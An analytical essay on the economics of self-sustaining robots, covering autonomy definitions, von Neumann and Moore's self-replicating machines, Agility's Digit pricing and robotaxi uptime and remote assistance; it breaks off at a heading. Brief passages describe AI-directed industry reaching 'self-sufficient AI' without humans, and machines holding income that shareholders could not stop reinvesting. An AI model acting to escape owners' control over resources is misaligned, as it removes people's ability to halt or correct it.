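# Robots that pay for themselves: economic viability, machine autonomy and the effects of robot labour

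## The argument that profitable robots could sustain themselves

A self-sustaining robot is one whose work pays for its own upkeep and eventual replacement. If the work brings in more than that, the surplus can buy further robots and the stock grows. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run consequences of artificial intelligence, went further in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that robots under AI control could eventually build the factories that make more robots, until human manual labour had little value in production. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, make a similar case in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). The conclusion that machines could do without people requires several assumptions beyond the premise that some robots are profitable.

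The argument concerns software-controlled robots, meaning machines that act on the physical world and whose moment-to-moment decisions come from software. Examples include driverless cars, humanoids and arms that pick mixed goods out of a bin. Official definitions are broader. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. The International Federation of Robotics uses a narrower ISO definition for its statistics on industrial robots (*Industrial robots*): an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes. Even this definition includes many machines that only replay a recorded movement.

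To set up a pre-programmed welding arm in a car plant, an engineer leads it through a series of positions, which the controller stores and the arm repeats. If a door panel arrives three centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot. A software-controlled arm instead locates the panel with a camera and computes a new path. The distinction is not sharp, since both arms run on software and some factory arms use a camera to correct a stored path, but it matters a lot for how much work robots could do. A stored path is profitable only where the same movement recurs often enough to cover the cost of the engineering around it, and most physical work is less repetitive than that. The newest control software uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, judges in a research note that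 these models are improving rapidly and that training data seems to limit them more than computing power does.

### What a robot has to earn

A robot is capital to its owner, who buys it once and earns income from it for years. Three quantities determine whether the purchase was worthwhile. Depreciation is the value the robot loses each year as it wears out or becomes outdated. The return on capital is the robot's yearly income after running costs and depreciation, as a share of the money tied up in it. The cost of capital is what that money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk, or the return that lenders and shareholders demand for supplying it.

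In a hypothetical case, a robot costs $50,000 and does work worth $30,000 a year. Electricity, repairs and supervision cost $10,000 a year, which leaves $20,000. If the robot lasts five years and is then scrap, depreciation is $10,000 a year, so the annual return is $10,000, or 20 per cent of the purchase price. If capital costs 10 per cent a year, the owner subtracts another $5,000 and has $5,000 left. This slightly overstates the cost of capital, because less money is tied up as the robot ages. The robot is economically viable, meaning that its work is worth at least its full cost, including the cost of capital.

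If the same robot wears out after two and a half years, depreciation doubles to $20,000 and the return falls to zero, although the robot does the same work each day at the same price. It would have to last a little over three years to cover the 10 per cent as well. The payback period, the time net earnings take to equal the purchase price, is two and a half years in both cases. A short payback period is therefore weak evidence on its own, because it does not show how long the machine will keep earning.

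### Three meanings of "autonomy"

People call a machine autonomous for at least three reasons, and arguments about self-sustaining robots go wrong when writers confuse them.

Roboticists usually call a machine autonomous if it acts without moment-to-moment human control. A draft revision of ISO's vocabulary similarly defines autonomy as an "ability to perform intended tasks". A company's driverless taxi is autonomous in this sense because it finds its own way through traffic, but the company receives the fares, and people clean and repair the taxi and replace its tyres.

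Economic autonomy is a machine's ability to earn income and decide how to spend it without a human approving each payment. *The Robot Economy* (Arduengo and Sentis, 2018) sketches how this might work. One robot posts a smart contract, a piece of code on a shared digital ledger that releases payment when its conditions are met. Another robot accepts and does the job, the computers that keep the ledger check the result, and the payment goes through. A delivery cart could collect its fees this way and pay for its own charging even if a remote operator did all the steering, so a machine can have economic autonomy without being able to operate by itself. Arduengo and Sentis see no justification for giving robots property rights. They want robots to trade under contract, as intermediaries in serving human needs.

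The remaining meaning is that the machine needs no human labour to continue. No such industrial machine exists, but the mathematician Edward F. Moore described one. Moore (1956), in *Artificial Living Plants*, proposed a solar-powered device for the seashore that would extract materials from air, water and sand, manufacture parts from them and assemble the parts into a copy of itself. Nobody would have to tend it. It would also have no income, since its owners would harvest the copies for, say, their magnesium. (A machine that needs no human labour can't have a human driver, so this kind of autonomy does bring freedom from human control along with it. It doesn't bring a bank account.)

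The ability to make copies is not enough to make a machine independent either. In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose described wooden blocks cut so that they could hook together in pairs. When a hooked pair was shaken in a channel among loose blocks, it caused the loose ones to hook into more pairs. The history *From Idea to Reality* recounts that the new pairs hooked together in the same way as the original. The blocks needed no software or money to do this, but somebody had to cut them and shake the channel.

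### The five premises

Set out in order, the argument that profitable robots could end up sustaining themselves needs all of these:

1. Robots become cheaper than the work they do.
2. The return is consistent: it holds up over the machine's whole life, after breakdowns, human assistance and price competition.
3. Whoever controls the surplus spends it on upkeep and on more robots.
4. Robots can build robots.
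5. Machines can replace the human inputs that remain, from mining and chipmaking to repair.

A robot company that reinvests a dependable return is an ordinary growing business. A launderette's washing machines also earn the money for their replacements. Robots that build robots would be new. Until they exist, every addition to the fleet requires human labour, and the fleet grows only as fast as people can make its parts. More money doesn't remove this limit, because even a company with a billion dollars can buy a gearbox only if people or machines are making gearboxes.

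Profit is evidence that a system can pay for its inputs, but not that it can produce them. The measure of production is closure, the share of the inputs a system needs that it can make itself. A robot industry at 95 per cent closure could be very profitable, but it would still stop once its stores ran out if the people supplying the other 5 per cent stopped work and nothing replaced them. Full closure corresponds to what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, calls "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could maintain and expand themselves if no humans remained.

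"Robots can build robots" is best read as a claim about a large set of machines working together. Davidson and Hadshar think individual robots probably won't be able to replicate. They expect that only a whole array of machines across a set of factories will be able to reproduce, with some making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. This is more plausible than one humanoid building another, but much harder to achieve, because the array has to cover every stage of production before final assembly.

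Davidson and Hadshar argue that incentives would lead to full automation. In their account, as robots improve, people keep only the tasks where they have a strong comparative advantage, and eventually robots outdo the best manual workers at everything. Forethought labels the piece a rough research note, and Davidson and Hadshar allow that humans may choose not to automate fully. Even if nobody chose to hold back, the profit motive might not lead to full automation, because a firm replaces a worker when the replacement is cheaper. If the last few jobs in the supply chain are awkward for machines and cheap to fill with people, firms have no profit motive to automate them, and closure could stall at a high level while every firm involved makes good money. Full automation would then require some other pressure, such as a war or a shortage of willing workers.

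None of the five premises requires a robot to own anything. A company with ordinary human shareholders could own robots, robot factories, mines and power stations, and its board could vote each year to reinvest the surplus. If its machines eventually took over every job in the chain, all five premises would hold, and all the money would still belong to people. Letting machines hold their own income is therefore a separate, optional step. It would not bring the system closer to making its own parts, such as gearboxes, but it would change who decides whether to reinvest. Shareholders can take the money out as dividends or stop the expansion, while a machine with its own account might do neither.

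### Where the idea came from

The premises about reproduction are the oldest in print. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, had signed it "Cellarius". He observed that machinery was already "begetting machinery", but that people still fed and mended the machines and managed their reproduction. Until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, he wrote, they would depend on humanity for the survival of their kind. He expected human self-interest to advance that development.

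But Butler wavered on the main point. He wrote that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later that the organs "may be ultimately developed". It is hard to know how seriously to take the letter, which looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines and ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. It contains no prices or rate of return.

John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, turned the reproduction premise into a well-defined problem in lectures in 1948 and 1949. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of its product plus the means to carry it out, so each machine ought to be simpler than its maker. His solution has three units and a tape. A control unit first has a copying unit duplicate the tape. A building unit then reads one copy as instructions and constructs the machine it describes.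 Finally, the control unit attaches the other copy to the new machine. If the tape describes the three units themselves, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape. Using the tape both as instructions and as something to copy without interpreting it avoids an endless regress of descriptions within descriptions. If the tape also describes an extra device, the new machine comes with that device attached, so a self-reproducing machine can make other things too.

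This shows that robots building robots involves no contradiction, but it shows little about the other inputs, because von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of finished parts floating within reach. He conceded that taking the parts as given might leave out the more important half of the problem. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add that he set aside fuel and energy, and that he never built the physical version or even finished designing it.

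Discussion of the economics of self-replicating machines began with Moore's seashore machine, which Freitas and Merkle call the first known proposal for a real-world use of such machines. Moore judged the machines by how long a population of them would take to double, allowing for breakdowns. Doubling in six months or a year would be very successful. If doubling took as long as it takes money to double at compound interest, about ten years at 7 per cent, the machine would be a poor investment. This applies the cost of capital to a population of machines instead of a single one. Moore also explained why anyone would build such a machine when an automatic factory is so much simpler to design. The factory produces goods at a constant rate, while one self-copying machine that takes a year to reproduce leads to more than a billion machines after 30 years.

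According to *From Idea to Reality*, Moore estimated that development would cost $50–70 million over five to ten years if all went well. Seventy years later, nobody has built one. Moore had expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part, and possibly beyond the technology of his day. In 1957 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached the same obstacle by asking what was the simplest workshop that could make all its own machines and then grow into a complete industrial plant.

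Shulman's version starts with AI that already outperforms the best human experts at mental work. Robots are still scarce, so AI systems use phones and headsets to direct people as they convert existing industry to robot production. Car makers produce over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots. Once there are enough robots, the automated industry builds its own factories and robots.

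Shulman says some of the better industrial robots cost around $50,000. If such a robot, expertly controlled and working around the clock, did work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, it would pay for itself in "some months". But today's $50,000 arm can't do everything a first-rate factory worker does, and good robot hands are expensive. Shulman himself says that machines able to do the whole job would cost more by default, though he expects mass production and AI-designed improvements to bring the price back down. His calculation also values the robot's work at today's wages, which might fall if a billion robots were built each year.

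His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that this was only the financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would diverge from it. The two differ because a robot's price today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory, which is depreciated over perhaps ten years. An industry trying to double within one year has to build a whole second factory in that year, which raises the capital cost of each robot roughly tenfold. Shulman thought cheaper production would offset the increase and still allow doubling in under a year. Whether or not he is right about the speed, a three-month financial payback does not show that a robot could build another robot in that time.

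## When a robot costs less than the work it does

Shulman's payback period of "some months" assumes a robot that works around the clock and does everything a good factory worker does. Few robots do either. A fair comparison has to count the work done as well as the hours. If a robot costs $20 an hour to run but does half as much work per hour as a person who costs $30, the same work costs $40 with the robot.

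### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

Task effectiveness is the work a robot completes in an hour, as a fraction of what a human worker completes in the same job. If a person moves 60 boxes an hour and a robot moves 30, the robot's task effectiveness is 0.5. Utilisation is the share of available hours in which the robot does paid work, and it determines how many hours the owner can spread the cost over. Together they give:

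> cost per human-equivalent hour = yearly cost ÷ (hours worked per year × task effectiveness)

A robot's yearly cost consists of depreciation, the cost of capital, software, maintenance and the wages of any supervisors. The robot is economically viable for the firm using it if this cost, converted to an hourly rate, is no higher than the cost of an hour of human labour, including payroll taxes and benefits.

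Rearranging the formula gives the break-even task effectiveness, which is the slowest a robot can work without losing money. It equals the robot's cost per hour worked divided by the cost of a human hour. For the robot that costs $20 an hour and the worker who costs $30, it is 0.67. Because the formula multiplies hours by effectiveness, a slow robot can make up for its speed by working more hours.

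### Renting a Digit

The best-documented prices for a humanoid come from Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. Agility went public in November 2026 by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company set up to combine with a private one. Its finances became public in a Form S-4, filed on 4 September, which US regulators require for such a merger.

*Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the company's illustrative prices for its next model, Digit 5, which it plans to deliver in 2027. Customers can pay for robots as a service, a contract under which the maker keeps ownership and the customer pays by the month or by the task. Agility's rate is about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Buying the robot costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and about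 $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes the robot lasts five years.

Rent is $102,000 a year, and adding a fifth of the deployment fee brings the annual cost to $107,000. Agility puts the cost of comparable human labour at about $200,000 a year, according to the Jordanian news site Khaberni. That covers two ten-hour shifts a day, 120 hours a week, including benefits, overheads and assumed pay rises. Over 52 weeks that is 6,240 hours, so the robot costs about $17 an hour and the human labour about $32. The break-even task effectiveness is 107 ÷ 200, or about 0.53, so a Digit working at half human speed would just miss it.

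A rented Digit costs $107,000 a year, which would buy about 3,340 hours of human labour at $32 an hour. That is the working year of 1.6 full-time employees, so the robot has to replace 1.6 people to break even. On a single shift of 2,080 hours a year, it replaces only one, even at full human speed. It then costs $51 an hour, and the customer loses $19 for every hour it works.

The $32 looks high for warehouse work. *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), which analyses the filing for the venture capital firm Dynamo, starts from the US median wage for hand labourers and material movers, about $18.38 an hour. Adding payroll costs or a staffing agency's markup brings it to between $24 and $28. At those rates, the break-even effectiveness rises from 0.53 to between 0.61 and 0.71 if the robot still works 120 hours a week.

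Sankar puts the break-even at 300 to 350 hours a month, or about two shifts. But this is $8,500 divided by the hourly cost of labour, so it assumes the robot works as fast as a person. At half speed, the requirement doubles to between 610 and 710 hours. A robot working 20 hours a day, every day of the month, would work only about 610 hours.

The current model of Digit probably couldn't work the 120 hours a week assumed in the cost comparison. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, a September 2026 press release from Agility Robotics, gives Digit 4's ratio of running time to charging time as 2:1. That allows at most 16 hours a day, or 96 hours in a six-day week. Digit 5 is supposed to run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which would allow almost 22 hours a day if nothing else stopped it. The company also says that Digits have logged more than 65,000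 hours of operation, which equals only about ten robots working for one year on that schedule.

The customer also needs 120 hours of work a week for the robot, because the rent is the same however many hours it works. Sankar points out that a robot that can work 20 hours a day may end up in a building that runs only one shift in February.

The $107,000 also excludes any supervision the customer pays for. If one person paid $32 an hour supervises ten robots, each robot costs another $20,000 a year, and the break-even effectiveness rises from 0.53 to 0.63. Stoppages and remote help raise it further.

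Labour shortages strengthen the case for using robots. If a warehouse can't fill a job at the going wage, the work goes undone without a robot, and the lost output may be worth more than the wage. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told CNBC that the company has a long list of customers trying to fill labour shortages, GeekWire reports. Such shortages are a good reason for some sites to pay more than $32 per human-equivalent hour, but a weaker reason to expect robots to replace workers whom employers can already hire.

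### Payback and net present value

A customer who buys the robot pays $220,000 upfront, then $36,000 a year. Khaberni reports that Agility estimates a payback period of about 1.1 years. Dividing $220,000 by $200,000 a year of human labour gives 1.1, so the estimate seems to leave out the yearly fee. With the fee included, the customer saves $164,000 a year and the payback period is about 1.3 years.

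That is still very fast, but the calculation has bigger problems than the omitted fee. It assumes that the robot works 120 hours every week of the year at full human speed, that each hour replaces labour costing $32, and that the employer can cut all those hours from the payroll. If a robot takes over a third of the duties of each of three workers, the employer saves nothing until it rearranges their jobs.

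Johnson made a similar claim in 2024, when he said that Digit would pay for itself in under two years compared with a worker costing $30 an hour (Crowe, 2024, *Here's what it could cost to hire a Digit humanoid*). In May 2026 the market research firm IDTechEx projected that the payback period for humanoids could fall to about 15 months with medium use and six months with heavy use, according to Khaberni's summary of its analysis. Both are projections rather than records of what customers have saved.

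A payback period leaves out how long the robot will keep earning and counts a dollar saved in year five as equal to a dollar today. Net present value fixes both problems. The buyer discounts each future saving at the cost of capital, adds up the discounted savings over the robot's life, and subtracts the initial outlay. If the result is positive, the robot is a better use of the money than an alternative that earns the cost of capital. At 10 per cent, a saving of $110 next year is worth $100 now, and a saving of $1 a year for five years is worth about $3.79.

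The table applies this to a purchased Digit with a five-year life, a 10 per cent cost of capital and no resale value.

| Hours a year | Task effectiveness | Cost of human labour | Yearly saving after the fee | Payback period | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,240 | 1.0 | $32 an hour | $164,000 | 1.3 years | +$402,000 |
| 6,240 | 0.5 | $32 an hour | $64,000 | 3.4 years | +$23,000 |
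| 6,240 | 0.5 | $26 an hour | $45,000 | 4.9 years | −$49,000 |
| 2,080 | 1.0 | $32 an hour | $31,000 | 7.2 years | −$104,000 |

With effectiveness at 0.5 and labour at $26 an hour, the robot pays back its price just before it wears out, but the buyer is still $49,000 worse off than if they had invested the money elsewhere. On a single shift, the robot wears out before it has paid for itself.

Buying is cheaper than renting for a customer who is sure to use the robot for five years. At $32 an hour and 120 hours a week, the break-even effectiveness for buying is 0.40 if capital is free and 0.47 if capital costs 10 per cent, compared with 0.53 for renting. But the buyer takes the risk that the robot sits idle or goes out of date.

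A lower purchase price would help only to a limited extent, because the fee for software and maintenance would remain. Khaberni cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that humanoids need to cost between $20,000 and $50,000 to compete with human labour across large parts of the economy. If Digit's price were $50,000 and nothing else changed, its annual cost would be $50,000 before the cost of capital, including $36,000 for software and maintenance. The robot would then be viable on a single shift at $32 an hour only if its task effectiveness were at least 0.75.

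### How much work the robots get through

There are very few published measurements to compare with these thresholds, and most of them come from companies with robots to sell.

UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, puts its Walker S2 humanoid at 30 to 50 per cent of human productivity. A seller has little reason to understate its product, so this is fairly good evidence that the Walker S2 is no more productive than that. The Kuavo, a humanoid from the Chinese company Leju, reportedly takes 35 to 40 seconds over a work cycle that a person finishes in 15, which is an effectiveness of roughly 0.38 to 0.43. At Digit's rental price and American wages, both robots would lose money even on a 120-hour week. This doesn't show that they lose money in China, where robot prices and wages are different.

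On a production line, the effective Kuavo figure is lower than 0.4. The cost formula only holds if a slow robot can catch up by working longer, as it can when moving boxes overnight. But if a line needs a finished piece every 15 seconds, a robot that takes 40 seconds holds up everyone after it. The factory would have to install and pay for three robots side by side, each doing a third of a person's work.

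The American company Figure AI has published more detail about its trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to company figures reported by Khaberni, the Figure 02 robot spent ten months picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them for welding. It worked ten hours a day, five days a week, running for more than 1,250 hours and handling more than 90,000 parts. Figure says the robot helped produce more than 30,000 cars.

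Those numbers work out at about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. We can't turn this into a task effectiveness without the rate of a human worker at the same station. The robot also can't have kept to its ten-hour days for the whole trial, because ten months of them would be over 2,100 hours. It worked at a rate of about 1,500 hours a year, and a robot rented on Agility's terms and used that little would cost $71 an hour. A trial isn't meant to maximise hours, and Figure used this one to find weaknesses in the arm and forearm for its next design. But the trial is evidence about only one task, and it doesn't show that the robot was worth its cost.

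A more recent trial looks better. In January 2026 the British company Humanoid tested its HMND 01 Alpha robot for two weeks at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Desai (2026), in *Agility Robotics Is Going Public at $2.5 Billion*, reports 60 tote moves an hour (a tote is a reusable plastic bin), more than eight hours of continuous running, and over 90 per cent of pick-and-place attempts succeeding without help. Desai guesses that a person manages 45 moves an hour, which would make the robot a third faster, but rates vary with the building and the weight of the totes. The robot also rolls on wheels, so the trial is weak evidence about Digit's walking speed. A success rate a little above 90 per cent could still leave several failures an hour for someone to sort out.

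There is less evidence about other prominent robots. Desai cites a Morgan Stanley report that the Optimus humanoids in Tesla's factories were generating training data in early 2026, not doing productive work. BMW announced in September 2026 that it had begun testing another humanoid, AEON, in Leipzig. *Nvidia-Backed Agility Robotics Goes Public at $2.5B in Humanoid Robot Milestone* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia site run by the logistics company GXO. That shows Digit can do the job repeatedly, but we would need the number of robot-hours behind those totes, and the human rate at the same site, to tell whether it works at 0.3 of human speed or 0.9.

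### Cheaper machines that do one thing

A humanoid robot that costs less than a human worker may still cost more than a specialised machine. Desai compares the cost of handling one item in a warehouse, assuming a humanoid that costs $250,000, lasts three years, works two shifts and matches the Siemens trial's 60 moves an hour. The humanoid costs about $0.53 a move, against $0.60 for a person. A Brightpick Autopicker, a mobile robot built for picking orders, rents for $1,900 a month and costs about $0.035 a pick. On these numbers, the humanoid costs about 15 times as much per item as the Autopicker.

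The comparison is rough and partly unfair to the humanoid. Desai assumes the Autopicker works all 8,760 hours of the year and the humanoid only 4,000. If both worked 4,000 hours, the Autopicker's cost would rise to about $0.08 a pick, and the ratio between their costs would fall from 15 to about seven. A pick is also a different task from a tote move, as Desai acknowledges. But the assumed 60 moves an hour is generous to the humanoid. If it worked at half the rate Desai gives for a person, each move would cost $1.40, more than twice the cost of a person doing it.

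Defenders of humanoids reply that buildings are made for people. Digit is about 5 feet 9 inches tall, and NVIDIA, an investor in Agility, describes it as designed to work in human-built environments "without costly facility modification". If a warehouse moves its aisles or adds a job at the top of a ramp, a specialised machine may be useless, while a humanoid could in principle walk over and start. In the cost formula, versatility raises the hours worked. A robot with only one shift's worth of totes to move might work a second shift at another job, cutting the cost of a rented Digit at human speed from $51 an hour to $26.

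A rented Digit costs $107,000 a year and an Autopicker $22,800, so a Digit has to replace four or five specialised machines to justify its price. It can only be in one place at a time, so it can only replace machines that would be idle for most of the day. Alternatively, a Digit that replaces only one machine could justify its price by saving the customer more than about $420,000 in building alterations over five years. Some sites must be like this, particularly small ones with many different jobs. A big distribution centre that moves totes all day is the opposite, and Agility has been selling to big warehouses.

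Desai suggests that the number of different tasks one Digit does in a shift would settle the question, and adds that Agility has never published that number. The point about facility modification is also weaker for the Digits already at work than for the one on order, because a robot that needs a fenced-off area requires changes to the building. Agility describes Digit 5, the model on order, as its first humanoid engineered to work close to people without physical safety barriers.

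This is bad news for humanoid makers, but it does not count against the premise that robots become cheaper than the work they do. An Autopicker navigates and picks goods under software control, so it is as much a robot as Digit is. If Desai's figures are even roughly right, it already does its one job for a fraction of what a person costs. Forethought's picture of robots building robots also relies on many kinds of machine rather than a single humanoid. It remains unclear how much of an economy's physical work is repetitive and concentrated enough to justify a dedicated machine.

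### Viable for the customer, viable for the maker

The customer pays the $8,500 a month to Agility, and a price that is profitable for one of them may bankrupt the other. In 2025 Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million.

Agility projects a healthy margin on each robot. According to Sankar, it expects the parts for a Digit 5 to cost about $150,000 at launch, installation roughly $15,000, and servicing another $15,000 a year. That totals $240,000 over five years, against revenue of $535,000 from a rented robot or $400,000 from one sold outright. A rented robot would therefore leave $295,000 to cover the company's other costs.

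Those projections leave a lot of room for a lower price. The robot costs Agility about $48,000 a year before overheads and the cost of capital. With a 120-hour week and labour at $32 an hour, any task effectiveness above 0.24 allows a price at which both Agility and the customer gain. On a single shift, the threshold is 0.72. So a Digit that is too slow to justify $8,500 a month might still be worth making, if Agility can build it at the projected cost and can operate on a smaller margin.

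Agility's 2025 accounts give little support to the first condition. Its cost of goods sold was two and a half times its net sales. That cost covers labour, overheads and deployment as well as parts, and it was spread over a handful of robots. Sankar still takes it as a sign that each robot cost well over $150,000 to build. *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's Nasdaq listing, puts the loss on sales at $2.7 million before research spending.

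The rest of the operating loss is harder to interpret. Companies developing a new machine usually spend far more than they earn, and the Russian report attributes about $38 million of Agility's total loss to paying employees in shares, which uses no cash. A loss of this kind doesn't show that the robot is uneconomic, but at $59,000 a year from each rented robot, Agility would need about 2,400 of them at work to offset a loss the size of 2025's. The company's illustrative schedule has about 800 Digit 5s deployed in 2027 and about 7,000 in 2030.

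There is little evidence so far that customers will pay the full price. Sankar found that nearly two thirds of Agility's 2025 revenue came from parties with a stake in the company, and most of it from one investor who bought five robots at $210,000 each. Agility's $300 million of orders is a single three-year rental contract for 1,000 robots, conditional on contractual milestones and on the robot's features. The rent is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the list price of $8,500 a month, but the customer also receives warrants (rights to buy Agility shares) as the robots go into service, so the real price is lower by the value of the warrants.

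Renting also means that Agility pays for each robot long before the customer does. At launch costs, the rent takes about 21 months to cover the parts, and 1,000 robots need $150 million of parts. The merger and related financing raised about $465 million before expenses, according to Gonzales, and Agility had already received $100 million of that. Lenders could finance much of the hardware. Sankar assumes a loan for 80 per cent of the parts cost at 12 per cent interest over three years, which adds about $23,500 in interest per robot. The projected margin easily covers that if the customer keeps paying.

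A customer who signs for three years pays the same rent whether the robot is busy or idle, so low utilisation hurts Agility only when the contract comes up for renewal. If the customer then returns the robot, Agility has to find another customer for a used machine with two years left of its assumed five-year life. That assumption may be optimistic too. In 2025 Agility wrote down its assets by $2.8 million, which Sankar interprets as older Digits being written off early, although the filing does not identify the assets. For a customer who buys the robot, a three-year life would raise the yearly cost before capital from $80,000 to $109,000, and the break-even effectiveness from 0.40 to 0.55.

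## What makes the return consistent: reliability, human support and robotaxis

Nobody can check Agility's assumption that a Digit lasts five years until some have worked that long. Driverless taxis give better evidence, because the public already buys millions of rides in them. The Chinese operator Pony.ai announced that its newest cars were covering their own costs in Guangzhou in late 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026.

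A robotaxi's daily revenue varies a lot. The company press release *Pony.ai Reports 160% Year Over Year Revenue Growth in Robotaxi Services* (2026) reports a record day in Shenzhen of RMB 394 per car, from 25 rides. Another release, *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*, gives the February average as RMB 338 from 23 rides. For most of 2025, Pony's cars across China averaged only 15 rides a day, which would bring in about RMB 220 at February's revenue per ride. A car that costs RMB 300 a day would make RMB 94 on the record day and lose RMB 80 on a 15-ride day.

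A return that looks good for a month can disappear over the machine's life because of weak demand, downtime, repairs, remote human help, or falling prices as competitors enter.

### Downtime

Uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which a machine is working:

> uptime = average running time between stoppages ÷ (average running time between stoppages + average time to fix one)

A robot that runs for 99 hours between stoppages and takes an hour to fix has 99 per cent uptime. A factory that never closes runs for 720 hours in a 30-day month, so 99 per cent uptime means 7.2 hours of stoppage. (It means about five hours if the factory runs two eight-hour shifts a day.) At 99.99 per cent, the robot stops for about four minutes a month.

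When a robot is down 1 per cent of the time, or 7.2 hours a month, its own lost output costs little, and most of the expense comes from the other work that stops with it. If ten people who cost $32 an hour have to wait for the robot during those hours, the stoppage costs about $2,300 a month, a quarter of the cost of renting a Digit.

The problem gets worse when robots depend on each other, as on a production line where each robot needs the output of the one before it and there is no stock in between. If ten robots each have 99 per cent uptime and break down independently, the whole line runs only 90 per cent of the time. With 69 robots, it runs half the time. If each robot had 99.99 per cent uptime, a line of 69 would run more than 99 per cent of the time, so manufacturers have good reason to ask for the higher figure. Keeping stock between stations helps, but it costs money and takes up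 floor space.

Uptime also depends on how often the robot fails at its task. A warehouse robot that moves 60 boxes an hour and drops one in 100 fails every 100 minutes on average. If someone needs five minutes to sort out each failure, uptime is about 95 per cent. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, recalls that Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent.

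A breakdown disrupts a taxi fleet less than a production line because the cars work independently. When one car in 100 is in the garage, the fleet loses about 1 per cent of its capacity. But cars that share software can all have the same problem at once, and spare cars don't protect against that. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 per cent below June. They recovered to a record 357,000 a week in September as freeway access returned, though the pause may not explain the whole dip.

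### Repair and working life

Lee thinks a robot would not be economically viable if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. Agility projects that servicing Digit will cost $15,000 a year, or about $290 a week, which would have to cover the transport and the technician as well as the motor.

His real example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements at four miles an hour. About six years before the conversation, Lee watched them bring people lunch at George Mason University. They worked so well that he wrote they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee says he can't tell exactly why. He doubts that the hardware needed a breakthrough. He suspects a combination of thin margins, the labour of maintaining the robots, and the engineering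 needed to make them more reliable and easier to repair.

Some invented numbers show how these causes could work together. Suppose a robot makes 50 cents of profit on each delivery, and sending someone to rescue a stuck robot costs $10. One rescue uses up the profit from 20 deliveries, so to make money the robot has to complete more than 95 per cent of its trips without one. If it made $5 a delivery, it would break even with a rescue every second trip. A machine can work well and still be a poor investment, because a low-priced job earns too little to cover much human help. Lee's account is a recollection and a guess, made without Starship's financial records, so local permits or a lack of customers may have mattered as much.

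Repairs also affect how long a machine lasts. Pony's finance chief says in MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that the company spreads the cost of each new car over six years. The design life is 10 years or 600,000 kilometres, according to China Daily's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025). A car that covers 274 kilometres a day reaches the distance limit in six years.

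Waymo's cars seem to cover about that distance. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg figures that add up to at least 3,600 Waymo cars in 13 American metropolitan areas, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Hubbard reports that the company's California cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. With 2,100 cars in those two cities, that is about 170 miles (280 kilometres) per car per day. A Pony car driven that far each day would reach its design limit in just under six years.

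Six years is therefore a reasonable assumption if the cars last as designed. But Pony only began producing this model in mid-2025, so none has been in use long enough to confirm this. Collisions could also put some cars out of service early. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting any contact, however minor, or about one per car every two and a half years.

### Remote human help

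When a driverless taxi's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, a remote assistant can advise it without taking over the steering. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car in the quarter. That is about four per 100 rides, or a little under one per car per day.

Pony said in November 2025 that it was on track for one remote assistant per 30 cars, compared with one per 20 earlier in the year. The ratio counts only assistants on duty. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. One assistant on duty per 30 cars therefore means one employee for about every seven cars, not counting the people who clean and charge the cars.

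If 30 cars needed help as often as Waymo's, their assistant would receive about one request an hour. Even so, the company couldn't give each assistant hundreds of cars, because it has to staff for the busy periods. Requests come in bunches, for example when a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district, and a car blocking a junction can't wait an hour for its turn.

The first increases in the number of cars per assistant save the most. If an assistant costs $25 an hour, watching one car around the clock costs $600 a day. Sharing the assistant among ten cars reduces that to $60 per car, and sharing among 30 reduces it to $20. Going from 30 cars to 100 saves only another $14 per car. So a robot that needs constant remote control saves no labour, though its operator may work somewhere with lower wages, while a robot that needs help once a day is close to the minimum cost of support.

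### What a robotaxi earns and costs

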